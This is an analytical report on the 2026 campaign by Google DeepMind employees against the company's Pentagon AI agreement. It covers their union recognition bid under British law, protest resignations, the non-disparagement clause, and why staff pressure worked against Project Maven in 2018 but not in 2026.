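The demand to end military use went further than the April letter because it also covered the Pentagon's unclassified use of Gemini. One DeepMind employee explained why in Computer Weekly's *Google AI workers vote to unionise over IDF and US military tech*. Managers had repeatedly told staff that the military used their work only for administration. The employee accused Israel of genocide against Palestinians and said that even administrative help made it "cheaper, faster and more efficient".

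This objection differs from the one in the April letter, whose signatories were worried about uses that Google could not see. If an army is committing a grave crime, helping to run its payroll is objectionable even when Google can see what the software is doing. The argument depends on a judgement about the army and the war that colleagues who objected only to particular uses of AI might not share.

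A right to refuse projects would protect an employee's conscience without stopping the project, since Google could assign the work to someone else. It would also be hard to apply to Gemini. An engineer could decline to build a targeting tool for the Pentagon, but an engineer who makes Gemini better at reasoning improves it for every customer. To avoid contributing to military use, that engineer might have to stop working on DeepMind's main product.

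DeepMind staff in several countries were also considering protests and "research strikes", according to Computer Weekly. In a research strike, employees would keep working but avoid anything likely to significantly improve core products such as Gemini.

The unions gave DeepMind ten working days to recognise them voluntarily or agree to mediated talks. On 19 May its senior leaders rejected voluntary recognition but offered to continue discussions through Acas, a public body that helps settle workplace disputes. The Communication Workers Union's *Google AI Workers to Enter Union Recognition Talks* (2026) presented this as a step forward and predicted a formal ballot "in the coming months".

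### Resignations from June to October

Several employees left while the unions and DeepMind were talking. In June a Google director resigned over the company's AI contracts with the Pentagon, saying that management had "lost its moral compass" and that leaving had become "unavoidable" (Collins, 2026, *'Google Management Has Lost Its Moral Compass'*). The director was apparently the most senior employee known to have left over the agreement. The director's complaint was about Google's management, so better wording in the contract might not have resolved it.

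Alex Turner left DeepMind the same month and publicly explained his decision in July. According to Kanchwala's *'I Couldn't Stay In Good Conscience'*, he said the deal lacked safeguards against "killer robots" and mass surveillance with AI. His own proposal would have allowed some classified work, so Google might have kept him by insisting on different terms.

Sofia Liguori, the research engineer who had stopped working when the deal became public, resigned in the third week of October. She told Biddle that she was unwilling to keep working for Google when its products would contribute to killing and make it easier to "escalate the brutality of war". She objected to Google's contracts with both the United States and Israel. Biddle contrasted Liguori, who was worried about what people were already doing with AI, with other AI researchers who had recently quit because they feared it might turn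 against humanity.

In a letter to her colleagues she urged them to "stay human". She wrote that she could imagine a world in which AI helped to decarbonise electricity grids, which was close to the work she had joined DeepMind to do, but she did not think people were living in that world. She thought racing to deploy AI agents in present-day society was "a terrible idea" and would do more harm than good. Her objection was much broader than Turner's, because no Pentagon contract, however strict, would have resolved it.

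*DeepMind Employees Have Leverage* (Steinhorn, 2026) reports that Liguori was also concerned that DeepMind's military contracts did not require enough human oversight of automated "kill chains", which can lead to a person's death within seconds. As far as its wording is known, the Pentagon agreement mentions human oversight, but probably in terms that do not bind the Pentagon. Liguori told Steinhorn that by the end she "could not find motivation" in her daily work. Steinhorn adds that Liguori was too ashamed to keep working for Google.

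*Google DeepMind Resignations Put Pentagon AI Oversight Under Scrutiny* (EconoTimes, 2026) cites an October BBC report that other staff had left or were preparing to leave. Wollman (2026), writing in Hebrew for the Israeli news site ynet, described a group of DeepMind employees who had resigned in protest at the sale of AI for military use. They said oversight of how customers used the systems was inadequate, and that colleagues were afraid to criticise the company in case it damaged their careers.

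Google says it applies oversight to its public-sector work, EconoTimes reports. That need not contradict the departing employees, who complained about what happens after the sale, since Google can review a contract before signing it.

### DeepMind's ban on disparagement

When she resigned, Liguori also made public DeepMind's employment contract for researchers. Its non-disparagement clause, according to Steinhorn, bars employees for life from sharing negative opinions about DeepMind. Liguori looked for similar clauses at other leading AI laboratories and found none as restrictive. "Criticism is not disparagement," she said. Steinhorn calls her a whistleblower, but she disclosed this contract, not the Pentagon agreement.

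*Google Staffers Say They're Being Silenced From Telling the Public the Truth* (Wilkins, 2026) reported that staff in London were increasingly frustrated by these restrictions in early November. The clause is a separate grievance from the military contracts, but it affects what outsiders can learn about them. An employee who left over the Pentagon agreement might not have said so publicly, for fear of breaching a promise that never expires. There may therefore have been more resignations connected with the deal than are known. The known resignations may also overstate the deal's effect a little, since people often leave a job for several reasons and mention the most creditable one.

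Steinhorn reports that by December DeepMind was considering changing the clause in existing contracts, and credits Liguori's campaign. Employees still at the company told Steinhorn that the bad publicity might also have made managers more cautious with the union organisers. Steinhorn clearly sympathises with the organisers, and these employees had an interest in making the campaign look effective. Even so, a change to the clause would be one of the few concessions DeepMind staff have won since April, though it would only make Google's military work easier to criticise and would not restrict it.

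### Jeff Dean's departure

Jeff Dean left in August. No public evidence connects his departure with the Pentagon deal, and he had stayed for more than three months after Google signed it. He had spoken publicly against mass surveillance and signed the brief supporting Anthropic, and many staff had hoped that he would oppose the deal. His departure deprived the campaign of its best-placed potential ally.

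### How British union recognition works

If an employer will not recognise a union voluntarily, the union can seek recognition through the procedure in Schedule A1 of the Trade Union and Labour Relations (Consolidation) Act 1992, which Parliament has amended several times.

The union begins by sending the employer a written request. The Central Arbitration Committee's form for employers, *Employer's Response* (2026), lists the usual outcomes: the employer did not respond, refused, or refused but was willing to negotiate. In its letter of 19 May, DeepMind refused but was willing to negotiate. The form also includes a question about whether the employer proposed bringing in Acas, which can help the two sides reach an agreement but cannot impose one.

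If the talks fail, the CWU and Unite can apply to the Central Arbitration Committee, the public body that rules on union recognition in England, Scotland and Wales. For the committee to let the application go ahead, at least 10% of the workers in the proposed bargaining unit, the group the unions want to bargain for, must already belong to either union.

Until April 2026 a union also had to persuade the Central Arbitration Committee that most of the unit would probably favour recognition. Unite was referring to this test when it asked Google staff to sign a petition showing majority support. Parliament has since removed the test, so an application can now succeed at this stage before the union has won over most of the staff. The committee accepted most applications even in the year before the change, according to its *2025/26 Annual Report* (2026).

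The next step is to settle who belongs in the bargaining unit. The committee invites the two sides to agree, and decides for them if they cannot. The CWU branch that represents DeepMind staff also sought recognition for British employees of the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, but could not agree with their formal employer about including managers. The committee scheduled a hearing for 29 October, according to Wiki Workers United's *UK bargaining unit scope negotiation goes to arbitration* (2026). The same question could easily arise at DeepMind, where a senior researcher may also manage a team.

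The committee can then order a secret ballot of everyone in the unit, including non-members. If most of the unit already belong to the union, the committee can declare the union recognised without a ballot, although it may still hold one in some circumstances.

To win a ballot, the union needs more votes for recognition than against. Before April 2026, at least 40% of the whole unit also had to vote in favour. If 160 people in a unit of 1,200 voted in favour and 140 against, the union would win under the present rule, but under the old one it would have needed 480 votes. Low turnout therefore threatens the DeepMind campaign less than it would have a year earlier. The organisers told Steinhorn that they still hoped more than half of the office would vote, presumably because a union chosen by 160 people out of 1,200 would struggle to claim that it spoke for the staff.

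### What a recognised union could bargain over

Recognition through the committee requires an employer to negotiate over pay, hours and holidays. The two sides can agree to add other subjects. The employer has to follow an agreed or imposed procedure, but it does not have to accept the union's proposals.

None of the DeepMind organisers' four demands is about pay, hours or holidays. Employees told Steinhorn that the company had already pointed this out, arguing that staff could not use collective bargaining to decide which contracts or technologies they work on. The company is largely correct about what the law would force it to discuss, but the law would not prevent it from discussing military work, so refusing would be its own choice.

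The right to refuse a project is the most likely to become part of an agreement, because it concerns what an employer can require of an employee. DeepMind could accept it without cancelling any contract. An independent ethics body, or a promise to stop supplying armed forces, would take decisions away from Google's management. Those decisions would probably also involve Google executives in the United States, who are outside the British procedure. DeepMind's American employees are also outside it, and a British union would not represent them.

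Members could also strike, even without recognition. British law protects strikers from some legal consequences, but only if their dispute is mainly about employment matters such as their terms of work or the allocation of duties. A strike for the right to refuse projects would meet that test more easily than one to make Google leave its Pentagon contract. Liguori thinks DeepMind could not withstand a strike because people have to maintain Gemini continuously, but she told Steinhorn she was not saying staff were close to one.

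### The application of 12 November

The talks that began in May lasted nearly six months without producing an agreement. On 12 November the CWU and Unite asked the Central Arbitration Committee to confirm that they had enough support to trigger a ballot. WIRED, which saw the application, first reported it, and Bot Mutiny's *Google DeepMind Staff Seek UK Union Ballot* (2026) summarised WIRED's report.

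John Chadfield, the CWU's national officer for technology workers, complained that managers had "refused to come to the table". He said they had left the matter to human resources and labour relations staff, who treated it as "an administrative box-ticking exercise". Tom Hewett, a DeepMind spokesperson, told WIRED that the company had "acted in good faith from the outset" and had listened both to employees who wanted a union and to those who did not. He said DeepMind respected employees' right to make "an informed decision" about joining one.

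These accounts conflict less than they seem to. DeepMind evidently held meetings, and Chadfield complained about who attended them and how seriously those people took the unions' case. An employer may reasonably ask its labour relations specialists to handle a request for recognition. But they probably had no authority to offer anything on the Pentagon contract, so organisers who wanted to discuss it had good reason to feel they were talking to the wrong people.

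Hewett did not mention military work in the statement that Bot Mutiny reproduced. DeepMind's reply in May had also been about procedure. It told Nolan that the request was at a very early stage and that the company valued "constructive dialogue". Employees told Steinhorn that DeepMind had at first argued that unions were undemocratic. That objection is weak, because the process can end in a secret ballot of all the staff concerned, although it had more force in May, when only union members had voted.

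On the day of the application, the organisers emailed all of DeepMind's British staff and urged them to vote in the expected ballot. They wrote that they wanted "a say in how AI is developed and deployed". They also hoped that employees of OpenAI and Anthropic in Britain would copy their approach. Two organisers told Steinhorn that they had taken some inspiration from the student movement in Serbia, which avoids having named leaders. Leaving leaders unnamed suits a campaign whose members fear for their careers, but makes it harder for colleagues to know who would speak for them.

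The organisers' motives differ. Anger over the Israeli military's use of Google's technology in Gaza drove much of the early organising. One member told Steinhorn that they had joined because AI was helping authoritarian governments in general, in which they included the current US government. Employees who mainly want better job security could also vote for the union. This range of motives can help the campaign in a ballot, but a recognised union would have to decide which aims to press first.

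A third union, Prospect, had also begun recruiting at Google. Stan (2026) reported in *Google opens its UK offices to union recruiters* on 2 November that Google would let Prospect into its British offices, including King's Cross in London, after a new law gave unions a right to enter workplaces. Prospect is not part of the DeepMind application, so anyone who joined it would not count towards the membership that the CWU and Unite need. Google's decision is weak evidence that it had become friendlier to unions, since the law had changed first.

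### The status of the ballot and the size of the unit

By early December the committee had not published a decision on the unions' November application for a ballot, and nobody had ordered one. A ballot was likely, given how many applications the committee accepts and how low the membership requirement is. Steinhorn wrote on 1 December as if it were certain, referring to an "upcoming union election". Bot Mutiny was more careful, noting that WIRED had given no date for a ballot or for the committee's decision.

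The reported size of the bargaining unit also varies. WIRED reports that recognition would cover roughly 1,000 people in product-focused roles. Bot Mutiny says that these people "would qualify for union membership", but DeepMind staff can already join a union. Recognition would let the unions bargain for them. Steinhorn gives 1,200 as both the number of people the unions would represent and the size of the whole London office.

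The simplest explanation is that the office has about 1,200 people and the unions applied to represent most of them, leaving out some roles. WIRED's figure is the better one for the application because its reporter saw the document. But that figure is only the unions' proposal, and DeepMind could argue for a larger or smaller unit, which might affect the result. For example, if the organisers' support is concentrated among researchers who work on Gemini, adding 200 people from other departments could make the ballot harder to win.

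Two recent cases give a rough idea of how long the process could take. The rail workers' union applied for recognition at Premier Rail Services on 22 April and won it in the Central Arbitration Committee's *Recognition Decision* (2026) on 3 September, a little over four months later. The CWU applied in May 2025 to represent staff at a single Apple shop in Cambridge. On 1 June 2026, the Central Arbitration Committee's *Recognition Decision* (2026) declared that the union was not entitled to recognition. That application began under the older, stricter rules. If the DeepMind case took as long as the Premier Rail case, a decision would come in late March 2027. If it took as long as the Apple case, a decision would come in late November 2027.

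## Why staff pressure stopped a contract in 2018 and not in 2026

DeepMind staff turned to a union partly because petitions no longer seemed to work. One researcher told Nolan in May 2026 that a union might restore the leverage Google employees had in 2018, when the company gave up Project Maven. Current and former employees have several explanations for the loss of that leverage, some based on documented events and others mainly on their own opinions.

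### The two protests in numbers

Alphabet's workforce more than doubled, from 85,050 employees at the end of March 2018 (Alphabet, 2018) to 194,668 at the end of March 2026 (Alphabet, 2026), while the number of people who signed fell sharply.

| | 2018: Project Maven | 2026: Gemini on classified networks |
|---|---|---|
| Signatures | About 4,000 | About 600 on the day; reportedly 1,000 a week later |
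| Share of Alphabet's workforce | 4.7% | 0.3%, rising to 0.5% |
| Known resignations before the decision | At least 12 | None |
| Contract value | A few million dollars | Not public; a 2025 contract that it may extend had a $200 million ceiling |
| From protest to decision | About three months | Two months from the February appeals; hours from the April letter |
| Decision | No renewal | Google signed |

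The April letter would have needed more than 9,000 signatures to match the share of Google staff who signed in 2018. Both it and the February letter, which about 800 Google staff signed, fell far short.

The gap is much smaller inside DeepMind. According to GZERO Media, the 200 people who signed the 2024 DeepMind staff letter were about 5% of the laboratory's employees, which implies a staff of roughly 4,000. About 240 DeepMind employees signed in April 2026, which would be 6% of the 2024 workforce, or 4% if the workforce had since grown by half. Opposition at DeepMind was therefore about as common as it had been across Google in 2018, but few people elsewhere in the company signed.

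About a dozen people had resigned or were leaving by mid-May 2018, while Google was still defending the contract. Gizmodo (2018) called these the first known mass resignations at Google over a business decision. In 2026 all the known resignations came after Google signed the deal. Turner wrote in *Why I left Google DeepMind* that July that he knew of only one other person who had left over it. That person was René Mayrhofer, a director of Android platform security and evidently the director whose departure Collins reported.

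The staff's request in 2018 was also easier for Google to grant. Google had signed the Maven contract in September 2017 for 18 months, according to Fortune's *Google Won’t Continue Its A.I. Drone Deal With Pentagon After Staff Protests* (2018). On 1 June 2018 Diane Greene, then head of Google Cloud, told staff that the contract would end on schedule the following March and that there would be "no follow-on to Maven". Google therefore broke no promise to the Pentagon. It never adopted the policy that petitioners also demanded, under which neither Google nor its contractors would "ever build warfare technology" (Fortune, 2018).

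### Layoffs, firings and closed forums

Laura Nolan, who resigned from Google over Maven, thinks technology workers have lost influence because of layoffs and cost-cutting. She told Fortune that companies want to redirect money into AI and believe it may replace engineers. The anonymous DeepMind researcher in the same article agreed that shrinking workforces had made it harder for staff to push back.

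Google's own figures only partly support these opinions. Alphabet's workforce grew by almost 9,000 in the year to March 2026, though it may have cut some departments while hiring in others. DeepMind has had no layoffs in years, according to Steinhorn, and its managers worry about losing people. DeepMind's staff signed at a much higher rate than the rest of Google, as we would expect if job security made employees bolder. But they also build Gemini, so they may have signed because they care more about how it is used.

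Google dismissed about 50 people after the 2024 sit-ins. The Next Web's *In 2018, 4,000 Google employees killed a Pentagon contract* (2026) traces the company's harder line on staff dissent to the firing of Timnit Gebru and Margaret Mitchell, who led its Ethical AI team, in 2020 and 2021. Those disputes were not about military work, so they are weaker evidence of how Google treats staff who oppose such work. A more relevant case is still unresolved. According to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, an AI engineer in Britain alleges that Google unfairly dismissed him after he handed out flyers about military AI at DeepMind's London offices and urged colleagues to unionise. He says Google wrongly concluded that he had resigned. DeepMind disputes his account.

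About a third of the April signatories withheld their names, so some staff probably feared retaliation. Nobody knows how many others didn't sign for that reason.

Laura Nolan also said that Google responded to Maven by closing many internal mailing lists and its internal social network, which made organising harder. She had resigned over Maven, so she presumably learned some of this from former colleagues. Staff still organised the Dean petition quickly in February 2026. The closures may have hindered organising more in April, since some employees never heard about that month's letter.

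Google's managers were also more open about Maven than about the 2026 agreement. Gizmodo reported that Greene and others held several sessions in 2018 with speakers for and against the project. But the employees who resigned that spring complained that executives had become less transparent and less willing to listen. So some of the decline that people now date from Maven had begun before the staff won.

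### The principles and the late letter

The Maven protesters had no written standard on weapons and surveillance to appeal to. In May 2018 employees were still complaining that the promised policy had not appeared, and Google published its AI Principles a week after Greene's announcement. Google removed its written exclusions on weapons and surveillance in February 2025, and The Next Web argues that this took away the standard staff had used to challenge military projects. Because the Maven protesters had no such standard either, its removal cannot explain why the outcomes differed.

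Google cited its AI principles when it withdrew from the JEDI cloud competition in October 2018. By 2026 the principles no longer contained the written exclusions, so staff could not accuse the company of breaking its own rules. They could still have won as the Maven protesters did, by making the contract too unpopular to keep.

The April letter's timing explains why it failed on 27 April, but not why the protest has failed since. The letter reached Pichai on the day Google signed, when it was almost certainly too late to change the terms. However, Google had already known about staff objections for two months, since the February letter and the Dean petition. It also reversed course on Maven nine months after signing that contract, so a signature need not be final. By early December 2026, staff had been protesting against the signed agreement for more than seven months, over twice as long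 as the whole campaign against Maven, and Google had not changed its position.

The Maven contract had a known end date, so Google could let it expire instead of cancelling it. The end date of the 2026 agreement is not public.

### Rivals, money and retaliation

Google could also have argued in 2018 that the military would get the technology anyway, but it still gave up the Maven contract. Google said it was supplying only open-source software, which the military could have kept using without its help.

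The earlier agreements by OpenAI and xAI probably also helped Google by drawing public anger before its own deal appeared. Altman publicly apologised for OpenAI's "sloppy and opportunistic" deal. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a research professor at the Centre for the Future of Intelligence, considered Google's terms "strictly weaker" than OpenAI's on the available evidence, and told Nolan he was disappointed that they had attracted less public discussion.

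The Next Web says staff pressure worked in 2018 because Google's business did not depend on military contracts, but that is still true in 2026. Google Cloud's revenue was $20.0 billion in the first quarter of 2026, or about $220 million a day, which is more than the $200 million ceiling of the entire 2025 contract. The Pentagon could become a much larger customer, and The Next Web values the classified AI market at tens of billions of dollars, though it gives no source. But the prospect of a large defence contract did not stop Google from deciding to drop Maven in 2018, when it was also competing for JEDI, worth up to $10 billion.

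The penalty for refusing had clearly increased by 2026. Google left Maven without any punishment comparable to Anthropic's and later won a share of the Pentagon's main cloud contract. This explanation fits the facts well, but only the threat is documented. No public document or statement by a Google executive shows that fear of retaliation determined the company's decision.

The protests of 2024 help separate these explanations. At that time, Google's published exclusions were still in force, Hegseth had not yet written his any-lawful-use memo, and the government had not threatened to blacklist an American AI company. Google still kept Project Nimbus, dismissed the protesters and continued to sell to armed forces after the DeepMind letter. So it had stopped giving in to staff pressure before the events of 2025 and 2026. Nimbus was also a much bigger commitment than Maven. This suggests that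 Google gradually took on more government work and became less tolerant of staff who opposed it. The government's treatment of Anthropic then made it even riskier for Google to refuse.

On this evidence, the most likely explanation is that the 2026 protest was smaller and Google had much more to lose by giving way. The loss of the written principles and the late delivery of the April letter probably mattered less.

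### Raising the cost of a project

A DeepMind researcher told Nolan that employees' leverage had never been "very direct". Employees pointed out a problem, the researcher said, and made a controversial project so much trouble that it was no longer worth continuing. By this account, managers will drop a contract if the damage they expect from angry staff and bad publicity exceeds the contract's value plus any penalty for leaving.

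Maven fits this theory closely. Boing Boing's *Citing bad publicity and internal dissent, Google announces it won't renew contract* (2018) reproduces a Gizmodo report, based on three sources, of what Greene told staff. She reportedly said that Google would not choose to pursue Maven at that point because the backlash had been terrible for the company, and that it had taken on the work when it was pursuing military contracts more aggressively. This second-hand account is the closest thing to an official explanation, and it concerns the damage to Google rather than whether the work was wrong. A company that leaves for that reason may return when it expects less damage.

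The same pressure could still work in 2026. Public anger led OpenAI to quickly revise its surveillance wording, though not to give up the contract. Google's staff might have won a similar change with as much outside support, particularly if they had asked for specific wording. The April letter asked for complete refusal, which would have required Google to give up more.

Turner used this approach too. He wrote that he posted in DeepMind's discussion channel partly to make it harder for Google's leaders to stay silent. He hoped that criticising OpenAI's contract there would help colleagues recognise weak protections if Google offered them, so that such a deal would damage morale more.

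### A few people who are hard to replace

Turner approached Dean on a different theory, that AI teams depend on a few exceptional people. He first thought he might need to recruit ten of them, then decided that Dean alone could be enough.

Turner also preferred to rely on one person rather than ten because Pichai could divide a group. If several senior researchers threatened to leave together, Pichai could offer just some of them a retention bonus of, say, $15 million. Once a few had accepted, the others would doubt that the rest would leave, and each would conclude that leaving alone would achieve nothing. Turner found several senior employees who signalled that they would support Dean, but he designed the plan not to depend on them.

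Maven is evidence against the strongest version of this theory. Thousands of signatures, about a dozen resignations and bad publicity led Google to give up the contract without any known threat from someone of Dean's standing. Turner could answer that those methods worked only because Maven was worth little, and that Google had learned to withstand them by 2026. Both theories may be partly right, since the departure of an essential researcher is one of the largest losses staff can inflict on Google.

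Anthropic's refusal came from its chief executive, whose staff did not need to press him into it. Google employees, by contrast, were trying to change the mind of a chief executive who, as far as outsiders can tell, wanted the agreement.

### What Dean's case can show

Dean was the obvious person to test Turner's theory by threatening to resign, but he probably never did, though only the people involved know. Turner infers that Dean made no threat from the contract's lack of binding limits, but this assumes that a threat would have worked, which is the point in question. The contract would also lack those limits if Dean had threatened to resign and Pichai had signed anyway.

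Dean's departure in August does show how highly Google valued him. Pichai tried over several meetings to persuade him and three colleagues to stay, according to a news report that Turner quotes. Alphabet's shares fell about 5% on the news of that day's changes, Fortune (2026) reported, but the fall cannot be attributed to Dean alone because Hassabis also stepped down as DeepMind's chief executive. Google was already in some difficulty. Axios' *Google's AI leadership shuffle* (2026) reported that Gemini 3.5 Pro was months behind schedule and that one of Gemini's leaders had joined a competitor.

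All this supports Turner's premise that Google badly wants to keep a few people, but it does not show that those people could have stopped the Pentagon agreement. An employer may offer someone money, freedom or a better job to stay and still refuse to let that person choose its customers.

Dean also left with Google's backing. He co-founded Discovery Loop, a public benefit corporation that aims to automate research in machine learning, science and engineering. Pichai wrote in Google's *The next chapter of our AI momentum* that Google would be a founding investor and cloud partner and would collaborate with the new company on research. Dean told the New York Times that being outside a public company would leave the team freer to make choices not purely in its financial interest. That remark could reflect unhappiness about a military contract, but almost any founder might make it.

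Turner added a note to his essay saying that Dean had "honored" his 2018 pledge on autonomous weapons by leaving, whatever his reasons. That is fair, since Dean no longer works for a company that supplies the Pentagon on these terms. But his resignation does not show whether staff can influence Google. A resignation puts pressure on an employer only if the employer knows what would prevent it, and Dean has not publicly asked Google to change the agreement.

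### Signs of influence in 2026

Staff dissent did have some effects in 2026. The staff brief supporting Anthropic reportedly added to doubts the Pentagon had held about Google as a supplier since the 2018 Maven protest. Those doubts may have slowed the negotiations, but they did not stop the deal or visibly improve its terms.

Google's withdrawal from the drone-swarm contest is better evidence that internal objections can stop a project. However, it came before the February appeals, so the campaign did not cause it. Some reviewers may have remembered Maven, but no public evidence shows that they did.

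Since the signing, staff appear to have gained most on matters other than military work, such as the mediated talks with the unions and the possible change to the ban on disparagement. DeepMind's managers still seem to worry about publicity, at least over employment terms that they can easily change.

### Whether a union would change the balance

A union could help with the problem Turner saw in a coalition of senior researchers. Employees considering a protest often do not know how many colleagues would join them. They could find out through a ballot, and a strike would let them put pressure on Google without resigning one by one. Retention bonuses for a few top researchers would also do less to break a strike by several hundred people.

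The employees Steinhorn interviewed think they have unusual leverage because skilled researchers are scarce and models change so fast that replacements would struggle to catch up. The Next Web is less sure, since every AI laboratory is hiring from the same pool. Competition for researchers makes them harder to replace, but it also gives Google experienced people to recruit. Some organisers think they must act soon, before companies can claim that AI is able to do the researchers' jobs.

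Unions remain rare in the industry. Steinhorn cites US Bureau of Labor Statistics figures showing that 3.7% of workers in computer and mathematical occupations are unionised, against 10% of workers elsewhere. The DeepMind application covers only about 1,000 people in Britain, roughly half a percent of Alphabet's workforce. If Turner is right about how AI teams work, these employees' importance to Gemini matters more than their number. But many of the people who could disrupt Gemini's development are in the United States and would not be in the bargaining unit.

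The unions have little direct legal power over military contracts. DeepMind has already presented the issue narrowly, telling AFP that it had declined a request to bargain "on pay, hours and holiday", according to Alliance News' *Google rejects DeepMind UK staff move to unionise, offers talks* (2026). A union could still make the contracts more expensive for Google, for example by winning staff the right to refuse projects. If 50 engineers used that right, managers would have to find replacements or delay the work.

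The researcher who spoke to Nolan about restoring leverage hoped for more than that: a seat in Google's ethics reviews or even on Alphabet's board. Hassabis also wanted to be at the table, but a union's representative would not owe the position to Pichai and could report back to members. The representative still could not review uses that Google never hears about, so a seat would be most useful when Google negotiates its next military contract or decides whether to renew this one.
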